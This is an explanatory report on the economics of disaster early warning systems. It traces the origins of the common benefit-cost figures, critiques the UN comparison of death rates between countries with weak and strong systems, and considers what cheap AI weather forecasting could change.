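# The cost-effectiveness of disaster early warning systems, and what cheap AI forecasting changes

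## What an early warning system does and how its worth is measured

An early warning system is the people, equipment and procedures that detect a hazard, forecast it, warn those at risk and help them act in time. The hazard may be a cyclone, flood, heatwave, tsunami or landslide. The UN calls a system that handles several of these a multi-hazard early warning system. Two UN bodies count how many countries have one: the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which national weather services belong to, and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR).

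Disasters killed an average of 37,900 people and affected about 100 million a year over the past decade, according to government reports in UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics*. Warnings have a reputation as the cheapest way to reduce those numbers. In its annual report for 2025, UNDRR said disaster risk reduction in poor, high-risk countries regularly returns more than ten to one, but that figure covers sea walls and building codes as well as warnings. UN agencies also cite death rates about six times higher in countries with weak warning systems than in countries with good ones.

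Weather forecasting has become much cheaper. A physics-based model predicts the weather by solving the equations of atmospheric motion, which takes a supercomputer. An AI model learns to predict the weather from past data, and once trained it needs a small fraction of the computing. This has raised hopes that a poor country could now protect all its people for very little money. Whether it can depends on how much of a warning system is forecasting, and on what people mean when they say a system is worth its cost or a country is covered.

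### The four parts

The UN scores an early warning system on four parts. Risk knowledge means knowing which streets flood, who lives on them and whose homes would not withstand a gale. Observation and forecasting covers the gauges, radars and satellites, and the models that use their readings. Dissemination means sending the warning by radio, siren, phone or a neighbour with a megaphone. Preparedness covers what must be in place for the warning to be useful, such as shelters, drills, evacuation plans and a budget for opening the shelters.

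The official definition, in WMO (2023), is that a multi-hazard early warning system tells people that dangerous weather is coming and informs how governments, communities and individuals can act to limit the harm. A weather office with excellent forecasts but no way to reach a fishing village does not meet this definition. An early warning system has four parts, and AI weather models directly affect the forecasting half of one of them.

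### One cyclone, from satellite to shelter

Take a cyclone 72 hours from a low, crowded coast. The hours here are invented; the order of events is the usual one.

Satellites photograph the cloud every few minutes, while buoys, ships and weather balloons measure pressure and wind. Forecast centres feed these readings into models, which produce the storm's likely track and a range of other possible tracks. Poor countries do not do this alone, because WMO has assigned regional centres to track tropical cyclones for their neighbours. The French weather service's office on La Réunion does it for the south-west Indian Ocean, including Madagascar. Sixty-six hours before landfall, the national weather service has a bulletin giving the storm's position, its wind speed and where it will probably come ashore.

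A forecaster still has to turn that bulletin into a warning that tells a family whether the sea will come into the house. This means combining the storm's track with the tide, the shape of the seabed and a map of the village's height above the sea. Then an official has to decide whether to order an evacuation. If the district evacuates and the storm turns away, people lose two days' work and may stay at home next time, but if it waits to be sure, the road floods. Suppose the order goes out 48 hours before landfall. The radio carries it at once, but volunteers don't reach the last villages until 30 hours before landfall, and by 12 hours before, the wind has made the road impassable.

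So the 72 hours have shrunk to 18, many of them at night. In that time the family has to hear, understand and believe the message, and they need a shelter that is unlocked and has room. Someone has to decide what to do with the goats, and someone has to carry the grandmother.

This sequence, from observation to forecast, warning, receipt and protective action, is the warning chain, and if any step fails, the benefit is lost. The later steps take a lot of people. Before Tropical Cyclone Gezani reached Madagascar in February 2026, the Malagasy Red Cross partly activated a plan it had written in advance. UN News' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026) reports that some 600 door-to-door visits took warnings and evacuation help to between 80,000 and 100,000 people. That is well over a hundred people per visit, so either much of the message must have spread by word of mouth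 or a "visit" covered more than one household.

The warning chain can also fail at the start. In August 2026 a glacier collapse in Nepal sent rock, ice and water down a valley, leaving thousands of people dead, injured or missing and causing almost $3 billion of damage. Nepal had flood warning systems for the monsoon, but *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026) reported that the torrent swept many people away before they could send the data that would have triggered a warning. Phone calls from further up the valley saved some lives, and one headmaster, Rajendra Dawadi, moved 900 pupils out of a school without any official alert. A better weather forecast would hardly have helped, since the weather didn't trigger the disaster. In Peru, which has 528 glacial lakes at risk of overflowing, a glacier researcher told the same reporters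 that people have 15 to 20 minutes to get away once a debris flow begins.

### Putting a number on it

The usual measure of worth is the benefit-cost ratio: the present value of the losses a project avoids, divided by the present value of what it costs. "Present value" is there because the money arrives at different times. A government pays for radars now and avoids flood damage for decades, so economists discount, shrinking each future sum by a fixed percentage for every year of waiting. With a discount rate $r$, and with benefits $B_t$ and costs $C_t$ in year $t$,

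$$\text{benefit-cost ratio} = \frac{\sum_t B_t/(1+r)^t}{\sum_t C_t/(1+r)^t}.$$

At 5%, a million dollars of damage avoided twenty years from now counts as about $377,000 today. A dollar a year for twenty years counts as $12.46. With that factor, an invented national system looks like this:

A warning system that takes $10m to build and $2m a year to run costs $34.9m in present value, if each yearly amount is multiplied by a present-value factor of 12.46. If the system prevents $6m of property damage and saves 8 lives a year, with each life valued at $0.5m, its benefits are $10m a year, or $124.6m in present value. The ratio of benefits to costs is 3.6.

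The discount rate has a fairly small effect here because most of the costs, like the benefits, are spread over the years. At 8% the ratio falls only to 3.3. A system with high upfront costs and low running costs would be more sensitive to the discount rate.

The value placed on a life matters much more. The $500,000 in the example is a value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will give up for small reductions in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $50 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, then together they would pay $500,000 and could expect one death fewer. At $5 million per life, the same system returns 16.4 to one, and if lives are left out it returns 2.1. Because poorer people can pay less, values estimated from their choices are lower, with the awkward result that rescuing a family in a poor country raises the ratio by less than rescuing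 the same family in a rich one. An analyst can avoid this problem by reporting the cost per death averted, which in the example is about $218,000 before subtracting the property damage avoided.

The ratio also depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system. If half of the avoided losses would have been avoided anyway, the example's ratio drops from 3.6 to 1.8. This is the hardest input to know, since nobody can observe the same storm without the system. People without an official system usually still get some warning. Dawadi's pupils, for example, escaped because of a phone call. A study that credited the official system with every survivor in a warned district would wrongly include people like them.

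Evacuation figures mislead in a similar way. UN News cited two evacuations as examples of warnings that worked. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people after the Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025, and Ecuador moved more than 2,300 out of high-risk areas in the Galápagos, hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived. A wave that high can kill someone on a beach but leaves most of a town unharmed. Lives saved include only evacuees who would otherwise have died, surely far fewer than the number who moved, and the days of work that evacuees lost count as a cost.

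Other benefits and costs are easy to miss. UN News also described a tea farmer in Rwanda who heard that heavy rain was due within 48 hours, in time to reinforce her terraces, clear the water channels and store her dried leaves. The saved tea is a benefit that national loss databases are unlikely to record. In eastern Lima, more than 60 volunteers measure rain and pass the readings to the authorities. One of them, Raquel Izarra, uses a homemade gauge on her roof and sends the figures by WhatsApp. The volunteers' time is a cost of the system, but no ministry pays for it. Izarra told Jessop and colleagues that people sometimes stop monitoring because they need to earn money, and that even the monthly phone bill can be hard to pay.

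### Four meanings of "covered"

On 23 March 2022 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced that the UN would ensure that early warning systems protected every person on Earth within five years. The programme is called Early Warnings for All, and its deadline is the end of 2027. Guterres repeated the goal at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Kamal Kishore, the head of UNDRR, thinks the world is unlikely to meet it.

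How far off the world is depends on which of four things "covered" means:

1. A government reports that it has a system.
2. The system works in all four parts.
3. A person at risk receives a warning.
4. That person can act on it.

A government's report that a warning system exists, or evidence that its parts work, doesn't show how many people receive a warning or act on it. In this report, national coverage means the share of a country's people at risk who would receive a usable warning.

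The country counts come from WMO's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*, which it publishes yearly with UNDRR. In the edition of 11 November 2026, 136 countries report having a system, which is 70% of all countries, 17 more than in March 2025, and 143% more than in 2015. But Jessop and colleagues, who saw a draft, reported that only 64 countries, about a third of the world's total, have capability in all four parts. So the other 72 countries that report a system, more than half, lack capability in at least one part.

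Governments supply this information themselves, and some are frank about their systems' weaknesses. In UNDRR's slightly earlier tally, from 2026, 128 countries reported a system and 62 rated their own as limited to moderate. UNDRR also scores each system for completeness on a scale from 0 to 1, and groups where more countries report a system do not always score higher. As of October 2025, 22 of the 32 landlocked developing countries reported a system, about the same proportion as worldwide, but their average score was 0.48 against 0.54 globally. Only 17 of the 37 small island developing states reported one, with an average score of 0.56. By November 2026 the global score had risen to 0.559 from an earlier 0.353, according to NewsNext's *One in five people still lack early warning systems* (2026). Europe and Central Asia had the highest score, 0.630, and the Arab States had the lowest, 0.490.

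Averaging the parts into one score can also overstate how well a country is protected. A country with perfect maps, forecasts and broadcasting but nowhere for people to go would score 0.75. If a warning system protects people only when every part works, they are about as safe as if the country had no system.

Counts of countries are also often reported as counts of people. WMO's *State of Climate Services 2020 Report* (2020) found that 40% of 138 members had a multi-hazard system and concluded that one person in three was not covered. This does not follow, because countries' populations differ by a factor of thousands and a system on paper may reach few of the people living under it. Guterres's 2022 announcement repeated the claim that one-third of people were not covered. In November 2026 he said instead that about one in three countries had no system, which the count supports.

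The newer figure, that one person in five has no access to any warning system, may have a similar history. NewsNext gave it alongside the figure that 80% of people affected by disasters receive at least one warning, which Jessop and colleagues traced to a poll of people who had been through a disaster in the previous five years. The one in five appears to be the remaining 20%. If so, it describes disaster survivors who recall no warning, and applying it to the whole world's population is a guess. Even among people who received a warning, fewer than half in poorer countries could do anything about it.

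### If the forecast were nearly free

Cheap forecasting could matter in two ways, by lowering the cost of a system or by removing whatever keeps people uncovered.

If forecasting takes a quarter of the running budget of the invented system above, or $0.5m a year, making it free would cut the total cost from $34.9m to $28.7m and raise the benefit-cost ratio from 3.6 to 4.3. That is a useful gain, but it would not make an unaffordable system affordable. The gain would be far larger if forecasting took most of the budget, so its actual share is one of the numbers to find.

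The main obstacle to getting people to safety can differ between countries. Suppose 100 people are in the path of storms, the weather service forecasts 80% of the storms in time, warnings reach 80% of the people, and half of those warned can act. If the steps are independent, 32 people get to safety. A perfect forecast would raise that to 40, while helping 80% of warned people to act would raise it to 51 with no change in the forecast. In a country that forecasts only 30% of its storms, with the other rates unchanged, 12 people get to safety, and forecasting 80% of storms would nearly triple that number without any new shelters. The steps are not fully independent, because people who have sat through bad forecasts trust the next one less, so better forecasts help slightly more than this calculation implies.

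Guterres told the COP31 meeting that finance must reach the whole chain, down to the "volunteers knocking on doors". He also said that some European countries have more weather stations meeting global standards than all of Africa. Cheaper AI models would not add stations. How much AI changes for a given country depends on the share of its warning costs that goes to forecasting, and on the share of its people who are unprotected because forecasts are late, wrong or missing, rather than because good forecasts don't reach them or can't help them.

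## Where the benefit-cost figures come from

Most of the economic case for early warnings rests on three figures: a warning system repays its cost at least ten times over, 24 hours' notice cuts damage by 30%, and spending $800 million on systems in developing countries would avoid losses of $3 billion to $16 billion a year. The last two appear in the United Nations fact sheet *On Early Warnings for All* (2025) and in a WMO brochure (2025), which instead gives the return on a dollar as "up to 15 dollars".

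The UN credits its versions of the figures to the Global Commission on Adaptation, which Ban Ki-moon, Bill Gates and Kristalina Georgieva led. All three figures appear in one box of the commission's September 2019 report, *Adapt Now*. To the extent that they match earlier work, they go back to a 1970 simulation of flooded houses in one American river basin and a 2012 estimate that its author, a World Bank economist, offered as an order of magnitude.

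### A day's notice and 30% of the damage

The commission promised the 30% cut for a day's warning of "a coming storm or heat wave", but the closest match is a result about flood damage to houses. Harold Day, a civil engineer at Carnegie-Mellon University, studied what flood warnings were worth to householders along the Susquehanna River in New York, Pennsylvania and Maryland. The US Army Corps of Engineers had already listed about 60,000 buildings on the basin's urban floodplains, most of them family homes, and had worked out, room by room, the damage each depth of water would do. In a typical one-storey house with a basement, in the top price band, water three feet above the first floor did $14,655 of damage. Of that, $6,750 was to the structure, which residents couldn't move out of the water's reach.

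Day (1970), in *Flood Warning Benefit Evaluation*, took the movable items out of those tables and reran the Corps's computer program. With no warning, flooding cost householders an expected $3.04 million a year across 116 stretches of river. If everyone had more than 24 hours' notice and cleared their house, the saving was $918,000 a year, or 30%. With 12 to 24 hours' notice, the saving was 22%.

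The assumption that everyone acts on a warning is a strong one. For four cities Day also tried a version in which between a quarter and three-quarters of householders acted, depending on where the house stood relative to past floods, and the combined saving fell from 34% to 22%. In Carbondale, Pennsylvania, the saving was about nil even with a perfect response, because floods there mostly seep into basements and people had long since emptied theirs. Day left out shops, factories, farms, cars and deaths, so the total value of the warnings could well have been higher than the study found. But the 30% figure covers only furniture and appliances in 1960s American homes, with perfect compliance, and does not apply to heatwaves.

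Engineers later turned the result into "Day's curve", which shows the reduction in damage rising with the hours of notice. The 1970 report does not include this curve, and its graphs plot damage against water height. The National Hydrologic Warning Council (2006), an association of flood-warning specialists, used the curve to value the US Geological Survey's river gauges. It estimated that four hours' notice cuts damage by 10% and the next eight hours by a further 12%. The council had already used the same curve and similar methods to value the National Weather Service's river forecasts at $1.6 billion a year.

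Estimates from other floods fall both above and below Day's. One group of researchers estimated that 48 hours' notice reduces damage by more than 50%, while another, in a European project, concluded that warnings and the precautions that followed had cut flood costs by only 6%. When the Elbe and Danube flooded in 2002, 31% of people in the flooded areas took precautions, and 65% of those who took none said they had heard too late. In Saxony, 45% of businesses got no warning directly from the authorities, although it went out 20 hours ahead. The share of damage that falls on movable property also varies. A German study estimated it at a third for homes, 60% for services, 80% for manufacturing and 10% for infrastructure. A family whose main possession is a mud-walled house has fewer belongings to save and may have no upper floor to move them to.

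### Hallegatte's estimate, step by step

The $800 million figure has a clearer origin. *A Cost Effective Solution to Reduce Disaster Losses in Developing Countries* (Hallegatte, 2012) estimates what those countries would gain if their weather and warning services worked as well as Europe's. The estimate has four parts: property saved, lives saved, gains on days without disasters, and cost.

To estimate how much property damage warnings prevent, Hallegatte began with Europe, where floods cost about €4 billion a year and storms about €2.6 billion. For his low estimate, he assumed that forecasters predict half the floods and that a warning prevents 10% of the damage, which saves €200 million a year. For the high one, he assumed that they predict three-quarters and that a warning prevents half the damage, which saves €1.5 billion. Adding storms brings the estimated savings to between €460 million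 and €2.7 billion a year, or 0.003% to 0.017% of Europe's GDP. The calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms, a simplification he acknowledges in a footnote.

He then supposed that any country could save the same share of its GDP. He assumed that low-income countries already get 10% of that potential, lower-middle-income countries 20% and upper-middle-income countries half, loosely matching these percentages to a survey of how well national weather services function. The remaining gain is $324 million to $1.9 billion a year. Because the method scales with GDP, two-thirds of it goes to upper-middle-income countries. The combined share of all low-income countries is $11 million to $62 million a year. He assumed a cost of $10 million a year per country, so the higher figure would pay for six of them.

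The estimate of lives saved starts from the death rate in developing countries, where weather disasters killed about 43,000 people a year between 1970 and 2011, or 7.5 per million inhabitants. The rate in rich countries was 2.2. Hallegatte did not think warnings could close the whole gap, since houses, dikes and roads differ too. He assumed that good warnings would lower the rate to 4 per million, which would close about two-thirds of it. The 4 is a judgement, based mainly on Bangladesh, where a cyclone killed more than 140,000 people in 1991 and another killed about 3,400 in 2007. By 2007 the country had built up its shelters as well as its warnings.

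Cutting the death rate from 7.5 to 4 per million among 5.7 billion people would save about 20,000 lives a year, not the 23,000 Hallegatte gives. He seems to have used the number of people who would still die at the lower rate. The error is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate of 4 per million.

He counted each death as 30 lost years of healthy life and valued each year at $1,000 or $5,000. Those values come from the Copenhagen Consensus, a think tank that asks economists to rank ways of spending aid money. At $30,000 or $150,000 per life, the 23,000 lives are worth $700 million to $3.5 billion a year. For 20,000 lives, the range is $600 million to $3 billion.

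The largest part of the estimated benefit comes from everyday use of forecasts by farmers, power companies, airlines and builders, rather than from disasters. Weather-sensitive industries like these produce about a quarter of world GDP, and Hallegatte assumed that good forecasts raise their output by 0.1% to 1%. After subtracting the benefits each group of countries already gets, he estimated that developing countries could gain $3 billion to $30 billion a year, a tenfold range that comes from his initial assumption. The evidence he cites is patchy but also shows benefits: lettuce growers in New York State gained about 10%, and British road crews used 20–25% less salt. Analysts valued the weather services of several south-east European countries at 0.09% to 0.35% of GDP, compared with the 0.025% to 0.25% implied by his assumption.

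He budgeted $50 million per country over five years, including running costs. For 80 countries that is $800 million a year, which he rounded up to $1 billion. (The paper gives the five-year total as $2 billion, but 80 times $50 million is $4 billion, so the $800 million is correct.) The money covers local instruments, forecasters who adapt global forecasts to the country, the work of turning forecasts into warnings and sending them out, and training for the people who use them, but not shelters or roads.

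The price is this low because rich countries already pay for the satellites and global forecasts. The best-known estimate of the return on warnings treats the global forecast as free, so a cheaper one made with AI cannot lower the estimated cost. AI could lower the cost of local forecasting, or raise the benefits if the forecasts were also better.

Set against $1 billion a year, the benefits look like this.

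| Benefit | Low, $bn a year | High, $bn a year | Ratio to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property saved in disasters | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 to 2 |
| Lives saved | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.7 to 3.5 |
| All disaster losses avoided | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1 to 5.5 |
| Gains on ordinary days | 3.0 | 30.0 | 3 to 30 |
| Everything | 4.0 | 35.5 | 4 to 35.5 |

Hallegatte compared one year's costs with one year's benefits, so the ratios don't depend on a discount rate. People quote the ratio in the last row, usually as 4 to 36. Benefits from ordinary days make up three-quarters of the total at the low end and 85% at the high end. The third row covers what most people mean by an early warning system, and its ratio ranges from breaking even to 5.5.

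The commission seems to have used Hallegatte's work twice, in different forms. Its chapter on disasters cites one study for the claim that about $1 billion a year could bring total benefits of $4–36 billion, which is Hallegatte's result. Its summary box gives his unrounded cost, $800 million, but puts the benefit at $3–16 billion in avoided losses. That range is not in his paper, where avoided losses reach at most $5.5 billion. Some of the $16 billion may be gains on ordinary days mislabelled as avoided losses, or the figure may come from another source. The UN fact sheet's phrase "investing just $800 million" sounds like a single payment, but in Hallegatte's paper it is an annual cost.

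### Ten to one

The commission wrote that warning systems save lives and assets "worth at least ten times their cost". In its chart of five kinds of adaptation, warnings have a net benefit of about $0.1 trillion by 2030, out of $7.1 trillion for all five. At a ten-to-one return, that implies spending about $11 billion over the decade, or roughly $1 billion a year. This is close to Hallegatte's cost estimate, and ten lies within his range of 4 to 36. If the commission took its figure from his work, most of the return comes from farming, flying and power generation, and the commission was wrong to describe it as lives and assets saved.

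Hallegatte's numbers also give a ratio of ten if a life is valued more highly. At $500,000 a life, 20,000 lives a year are worth $10 billion, and adding property brings the ratio for disasters alone to between 10 and 12. At his own values, it is between 1 and 5. Whether warnings return ten to one on disaster losses therefore depends largely on whether a life in a poor country is valued at $500,000 or $30,000. Hallegatte thought his values were low for at least some of the countries he covered.

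The World Resources Institute (WRI), which helped to manage the commission, gives a newer figure of more than $10.50 back for every dollar. That figure covers adaptation projects in general, so, like UNDRR's ten to one for disaster risk reduction, it is of little use for judging warnings in particular.

### One system at a time

Hallegatte said that his method could give only orders of magnitude and that anyone planning to spend a substantial amount needed a local study. Several local studies exist, and their estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten.

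The highest of the three ratios considered here comes from a survey of 453 households in the Karnali river basin in western Nepal. Rai and colleagues (2020) estimated a benefit-cost ratio of 24 to 73 for the basin's flood warning system. Estimates like this depend on what people tell surveyors. A family can say which sacks of rice it moved, but it has to guess what it would have lost without a warning, and whether seeing the river rise would have been warning enough.

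Williams and colleagues (2022) compared two severe heatwaves in Adelaide, one in 2009, before the city had a warning system, and one in 2014, after it had one. They divided the fall in health-care costs by the cost of the warnings and got a ratio of 2.0 to 3.3. Because these savings were observed, they are better evidence than a larger figure from a questionnaire. But the study compares only two heatwaves, and people who remembered the first may have taken more care during the second even without warnings.

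The benefit-cost ratio of 6 that Fakhruddin and Schick (2019) reported for early warning in Samoa needs checking. Cyclone Evan did $103.3 million of damage there in December 2012. They estimated that early warning could have reduced that by $8.43 million, with a system costing $3.1 million, which gives a ratio of 2.7. To reach 6, the same system would have to reduce damage by that much in a little over two storms like Evan, or the benefits would have to include more than the damage avoided in that one storm.

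UN material has called over 80% of Evan's damage avoidable. The study's own figures give 8.2%, so the UN number may come from a misplaced decimal point. An 80% saving would have been about $83 million, and would have meant that a warning could protect most roofs and crops from a cyclone. The 8% is also much closer to the 6% from European floods than to the slogan's 30%, though the three figures cover different hazards and kinds of property.

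Hallegatte mentions a set of nine case studies from South and South-East Asia, in which the ratios run from 0.93 to more than 500.

### Why the ratios differ so much

Much of the spread comes from how often the hazard strikes. A warning system costs about the same every year but prevents losses only when there is a disaster. Suppose Samoa's $3.1 million keeps its system going for ten years. Without discounting, one storm like Evan in that time gives a ratio of 2.7, and two give 5.4. If such a storm comes only once in thirty years, the ratio is 0.9, and the system costs more than the property damage it prevents. A system on a river that floods in most monsoons can reach a ratio in the dozens even if its warnings are no better than Samoa's.

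The monetary value placed on a life can matter even more. Hallegatte used a deliberately cautious estimate of 200 lives saved a year in Europe. Those lives are worth €5 million at the lower Copenhagen price, and €200 million, forty times as much, at the €1 million per life that French transport planners use. Some studies, including Day's, put no monetary value on lives at all.

Analysts also disagree about which costs to count. Day valued householders' own labour at $4 to $8 an hour and assumed that moving back in took longer than moving out. This labour came to $173,000 a year in the best case. The warning service for the whole basin cost about $100,000 a year, and Day guessed that a third of that was for homes. With both costs included, the benefit-cost ratio is 4.5. Free forecasts would raise it only to 5.3, because the labour cost about five times as much as the forecasts. Most studies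 leave out householders' labour and the work of volunteers. Few estimate the cost of false alarms, although Hallegatte thought they could destroy a warning system altogether. He argued that unnecessary evacuations of New Orleans in 1998 and 2004 made people harder to evacuate before Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

Some of these savings are predicted and others observed. Day's 30% came from a model that assumes everyone obeys the warning. Surveys like the one in the Karnali basin ask people to imagine the flood without the warning, while the Adelaide team looked at what happened. The ratio from before-and-after evidence is the lowest of those in the last section, but there are too few studies to call this a rule.

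Publication bias probably raises the figures as well. Researchers have little reason to write about a warning system that nobody used. Hallegatte noted that studies of weather information are published when they find an effect, and that he knew of none reporting no effect. Only one of the nine Asian cases had a benefit-cost ratio below 1.

Two reviews of disaster risk reduction, covering dikes and stronger buildings as well as warnings, found the evidence weaker than its reputation suggests. Shreve and Kelman (2014) collected cost-benefit studies and concluded that on the whole they supported the spending. But few of the studies tested how sensitive their results were to their assumptions, asked how long the benefits would last, or considered harm the projects might do. Each ratio also depended so much on its setting that applying it to another country made little sense. Mechler (2016) found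 a good deal of rhetoric about disaster risk management paying for itself, but few hard facts. He thought cost-benefit analysis worked best for physical structures and less well for softer measures such as preparedness, where the result depends on how people behave. Warning systems are mostly softer measures.

### The case for paying anyway

Supporters of warning systems can accept nearly all of this. In a post on the World Bank's blog, Hallegatte acknowledged that the uncertainty was large but still concluded that the investment was particularly desirable in low- and middle-income countries. His low estimate of the overall benefit-cost ratio is 4, so the investment would break even if the benefits were only a quarter of what that estimate assumes.

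He also didn't count injuries, although disasters hurt more than a million people between 1988 and 2007. He left out lost output, which can equal the damage after a very large disaster, and the families who lose their savings and never recover. He applied the European percentage to asset losses in developing countries, although, unlike Europe, some of those countries are exposed to tropical cyclones.

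Warning systems also compare well with other ways of reducing disaster losses. In a World Bank study of Tunis, a warning system returned more than $5 for every dollar spent, while physical protection and strengthening buildings returned between $1 and $2. This comparison is more useful than a global ratio to a finance minister with a fixed budget, because the same analysts used the same assumptions about hazards and the value of life for every option. A warning system is also cheap enough to try, at $10 million a year per country on Hallegatte's figures. If the full $1 billion saved 20,000 lives and had no other benefit, the cost would be $50,000 per life, or about $1,700 per year of healthy life.

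Whether that is good value depends on how much the funder is willing to spend per year of life. It is too expensive at $1,000 and good value at $5,000, and the Copenhagen Consensus has used both figures. The claim that even the low estimates justify the spending holds comfortably if gains on ordinary days count, since those gains alone are three times the cost. The case is much closer for disasters alone. Of the $1 billion at the bottom of that range, $700 million is the value of lives saved, which assumes that good warnings would cut the death rate from 7.5 per million to 4. If warnings cut it by half as much, the low-end benefit-cost ratio for disasters alone falls to about 0.6.

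## What the UN death-rate comparison shows

Hallegatte had to guess how far good warnings lower a country's death rate, and assumed 47%. The UN comparison appears to measure this reduction, since death rates are six times as high in countries with weak warning systems as in countries with strong ones. If the systems caused that whole gap, they would prevent 83% of deaths.

Countries that rate their own warning systems highly report fewer deaths, but they also tend to be richer, with sturdier houses and better hospitals. The comparison therefore can't show that the warning systems caused the difference.

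### Two groups and two averages

UNDRR and WMO compute the figure from numbers that governments enter in the Sendai Framework Monitor, the UN's online database for tracking a 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk. A country's completeness score, from 0 to 1, combines its scores on the four parts of a warning system. The government reports how many people in the country can be reached by warnings for the dissemination score, and what share of its local governments have a plan for acting on warnings for the preparedness score.

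UNDRR and WMO then split the countries at 0.5. Countries at or below that mark have "limited to moderate" systems, and countries above it have "substantial to comprehensive" ones. For each group they give an average mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths and missing persons that governments attribute to disasters, per 100,000 people. The first three editions gave these ratios:

| Edition | Countries scoring 0.5 or less | Countries scoring above 0.5 | Gap |
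|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.62 | 0.60 | 7.7 times |
| 2023 | 4.05 | 0.71 | 5.7 times |
| 2024 | 3.79 | 0.63 | 6.0 times |

The 2022 edition covered deaths from 2005 to 2021, and its footnote said some data might be missing because of inconsistent reporting. The last row comes from UNDRR's *2024 Report on the Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems* (2024), which covered 2005 to 2023. The death-rate ratio was nearly six in UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) and 6.1 in the 2026 edition, for which UN News used the same two group labels as before. If the later editions followed the same pattern, each added about a year of deaths to a count that still starts in 2005.

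In 2022 the low group held only countries scoring above 0, but the 2024 table labels it "0 to 0.5". By March 2022, 120 countries had reported on their warning systems, and 95 of them said they had one. The other 25, and the roughly 70 countries that had reported nothing, were in neither group under the 2022 rule. If the 2024 range includes 0, some countries with no system may since have joined the low group.

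### Weak systems and no systems

The UN compared weaker systems with stronger ones, but people who repeat the figure often describe it as comparing having a system with having none. Alsaidi (2026), in *Guterres*, a story for Syria's state news agency about the COP31 speech, reported that the Secretary-General had compared countries with comprehensive systems to "those without them". The headline went further and credited warning systems with cutting deaths sixfold. The WMO (2025) brochure also contrasted strong systems with "those without".

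The ratio is also quoted inconsistently. In October 2025 Guterres told WMO that mortality was "at least six times lower" in countries with good systems, according to Global Issues' *Climate science and early warnings key to saving lives* (2025). The edition current at the time gave "nearly six". In December 2025, after three newer editions had come out, the United Nations fact sheet still gave the 2022 figure of eight times. WMO's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2024* (2024) reported that low-scoring countries had nearly four times more people affected by disasters, but UNDRR's own table for that year gives 3.5.

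The UN's figure doesn't show how building a warning system would affect the death rate in a country that has none, because at least in 2022 the comparison didn't include such countries.

### Governments mark their own systems

UNDRR's *Multi-Hazard Early Warning System Custom Indicators & Methodologies for Computation* describes a longer list of optional measures for governments. A government that uses the list reports whether the public trusts official warnings and whether people at risk acted when an alert came. The main score covers neither, though they are the factors most likely to decide whether a warning saves anyone. In 2022, only about a third of WMO's members said they had ever evaluated how well their systems performed.

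The optional measures also apply only to "priority hazards", which each government picks. A good score may therefore be a poor guide to hazards that the government didn't pick or didn't foresee. In December 2018 a volcanic eruption and landslide sent a tsunami through Indonesia's Sunda Strait. Engineers had set up the tsunami warning system to respond to earthquakes, so it missed the wave.

Incomplete reporting may also affect the comparison. In 2022, 42% of countries reported on how they send out warnings, but only 20% reported on risk knowledge. If the UN counts a blank as zero and takes a simple average, a country whose warning system is excellent in all four parts but that reports on only two can't score more than 0.5, which puts it in the low group. Governments with few staff are the most likely to leave blanks, and most of them are in poor countries.

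A country can also change groups without protecting people any better. Suppose it scores 0.4 on each part and then adopts an AI weather model that raises its forecasting score to 1. Its average rises to 0.55, which moves it into the group whose death rate is one-sixth as high. But if the new forecasts never reach the villages, they won't reduce deaths there in the next flood.

### How income alone could produce the gap

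Comparing two groups of countries isolates the effect of warnings only if the groups are otherwise alike, and these groups are not. The least developed countries have the lowest scores, according to WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025). Poor countries also have more houses that collapse in a storm, fewer hospitals to treat the injured, and fewer roads and cars for evacuation. Countries also differ in their exposure to hazards. For example, Europe and Central Asia, the region with the highest average score, has almost no tropical cyclones.

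A hypothetical example with four countries shows how much this can matter. In it, warnings save nobody, and the death rate depends only on income, falling to a third when income triples.

| Country | Income per person | Score | Deaths per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 0.45 | 5.4 |
| B | $3,000 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| C | $6,000 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| D | $18,000 | 0.60 | 0.3 |

A and B fall in the low group and average 3.6 deaths per 100,000, while C and D average 0.6. The gap is sixfold even though warnings have helped no one in any of the four countries. Comparing countries within each group shows that it would be a mistake to credit the warnings for the gap. In each group, the country with the better warning system (A or C) has three times the death rate of the other because it is poorer. An analyst with the real data could catch the same mistake by comparing countries of similar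 income, which the UN's two averages don't do.

The real world isn't this extreme, but countries do differ in more than their warning systems. In its fact sheet, the United Nations says people in Africa, South Asia, South and Central America and small island states are 15 times more likely to die from climate-related disasters. That gap is more than twice as wide as the one between the two groups of countries in the warning-system comparison. UNDRR also found in 2025 that countries with more advanced strategies for reducing disaster risk tend to have more complete warning systems. Those strategies can include building codes and flood defences, which save lives whether or not anyone issues a warning.

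A second UN comparison helps separate the effect of warnings from other differences between the groups. In 2024, disasters affected 3,087 people per 100,000 in the low group and 881 in the high group. These figures include people who were hurt or fell ill, and people whose homes or livelihoods suffered. A warning can get a family out of a house but can't stop the house from flooding, so most of this gap must come from where people live and what they live in.

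Dividing the gap in death rates by the gap in people affected gives the ratio of deaths per affected person. For 2023, when the low-scoring group had about five times as many people affected, the ratio is 1.1. It is 1.7 for 2024 (6.0 divided by 3.5) and 1.9 for 2026, when the low-scoring group had 3.2 times as many people affected. So affected people in low-scoring countries were between 10% and 90% more likely to die than those in high-scoring countries.

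This adjustment is crude. It removes some of the benefit of warnings, because a warned family may avoid injury or save its livestock and so never count as affected. It also leaves in the effects of medical care and building safety, and governments count affected people even less consistently than they count the dead. But it reduces the gap from sixfold to less than twofold using only the UN's own numbers.

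### Which deaths, and from which years

The UN's definition covers deaths from any disaster and does not exclude earthquakes, which UNDRR lists among the hazards that remain hard to predict. A tsunami warning can get people off a beach, but how many people die in the shaking depends mainly on the buildings.

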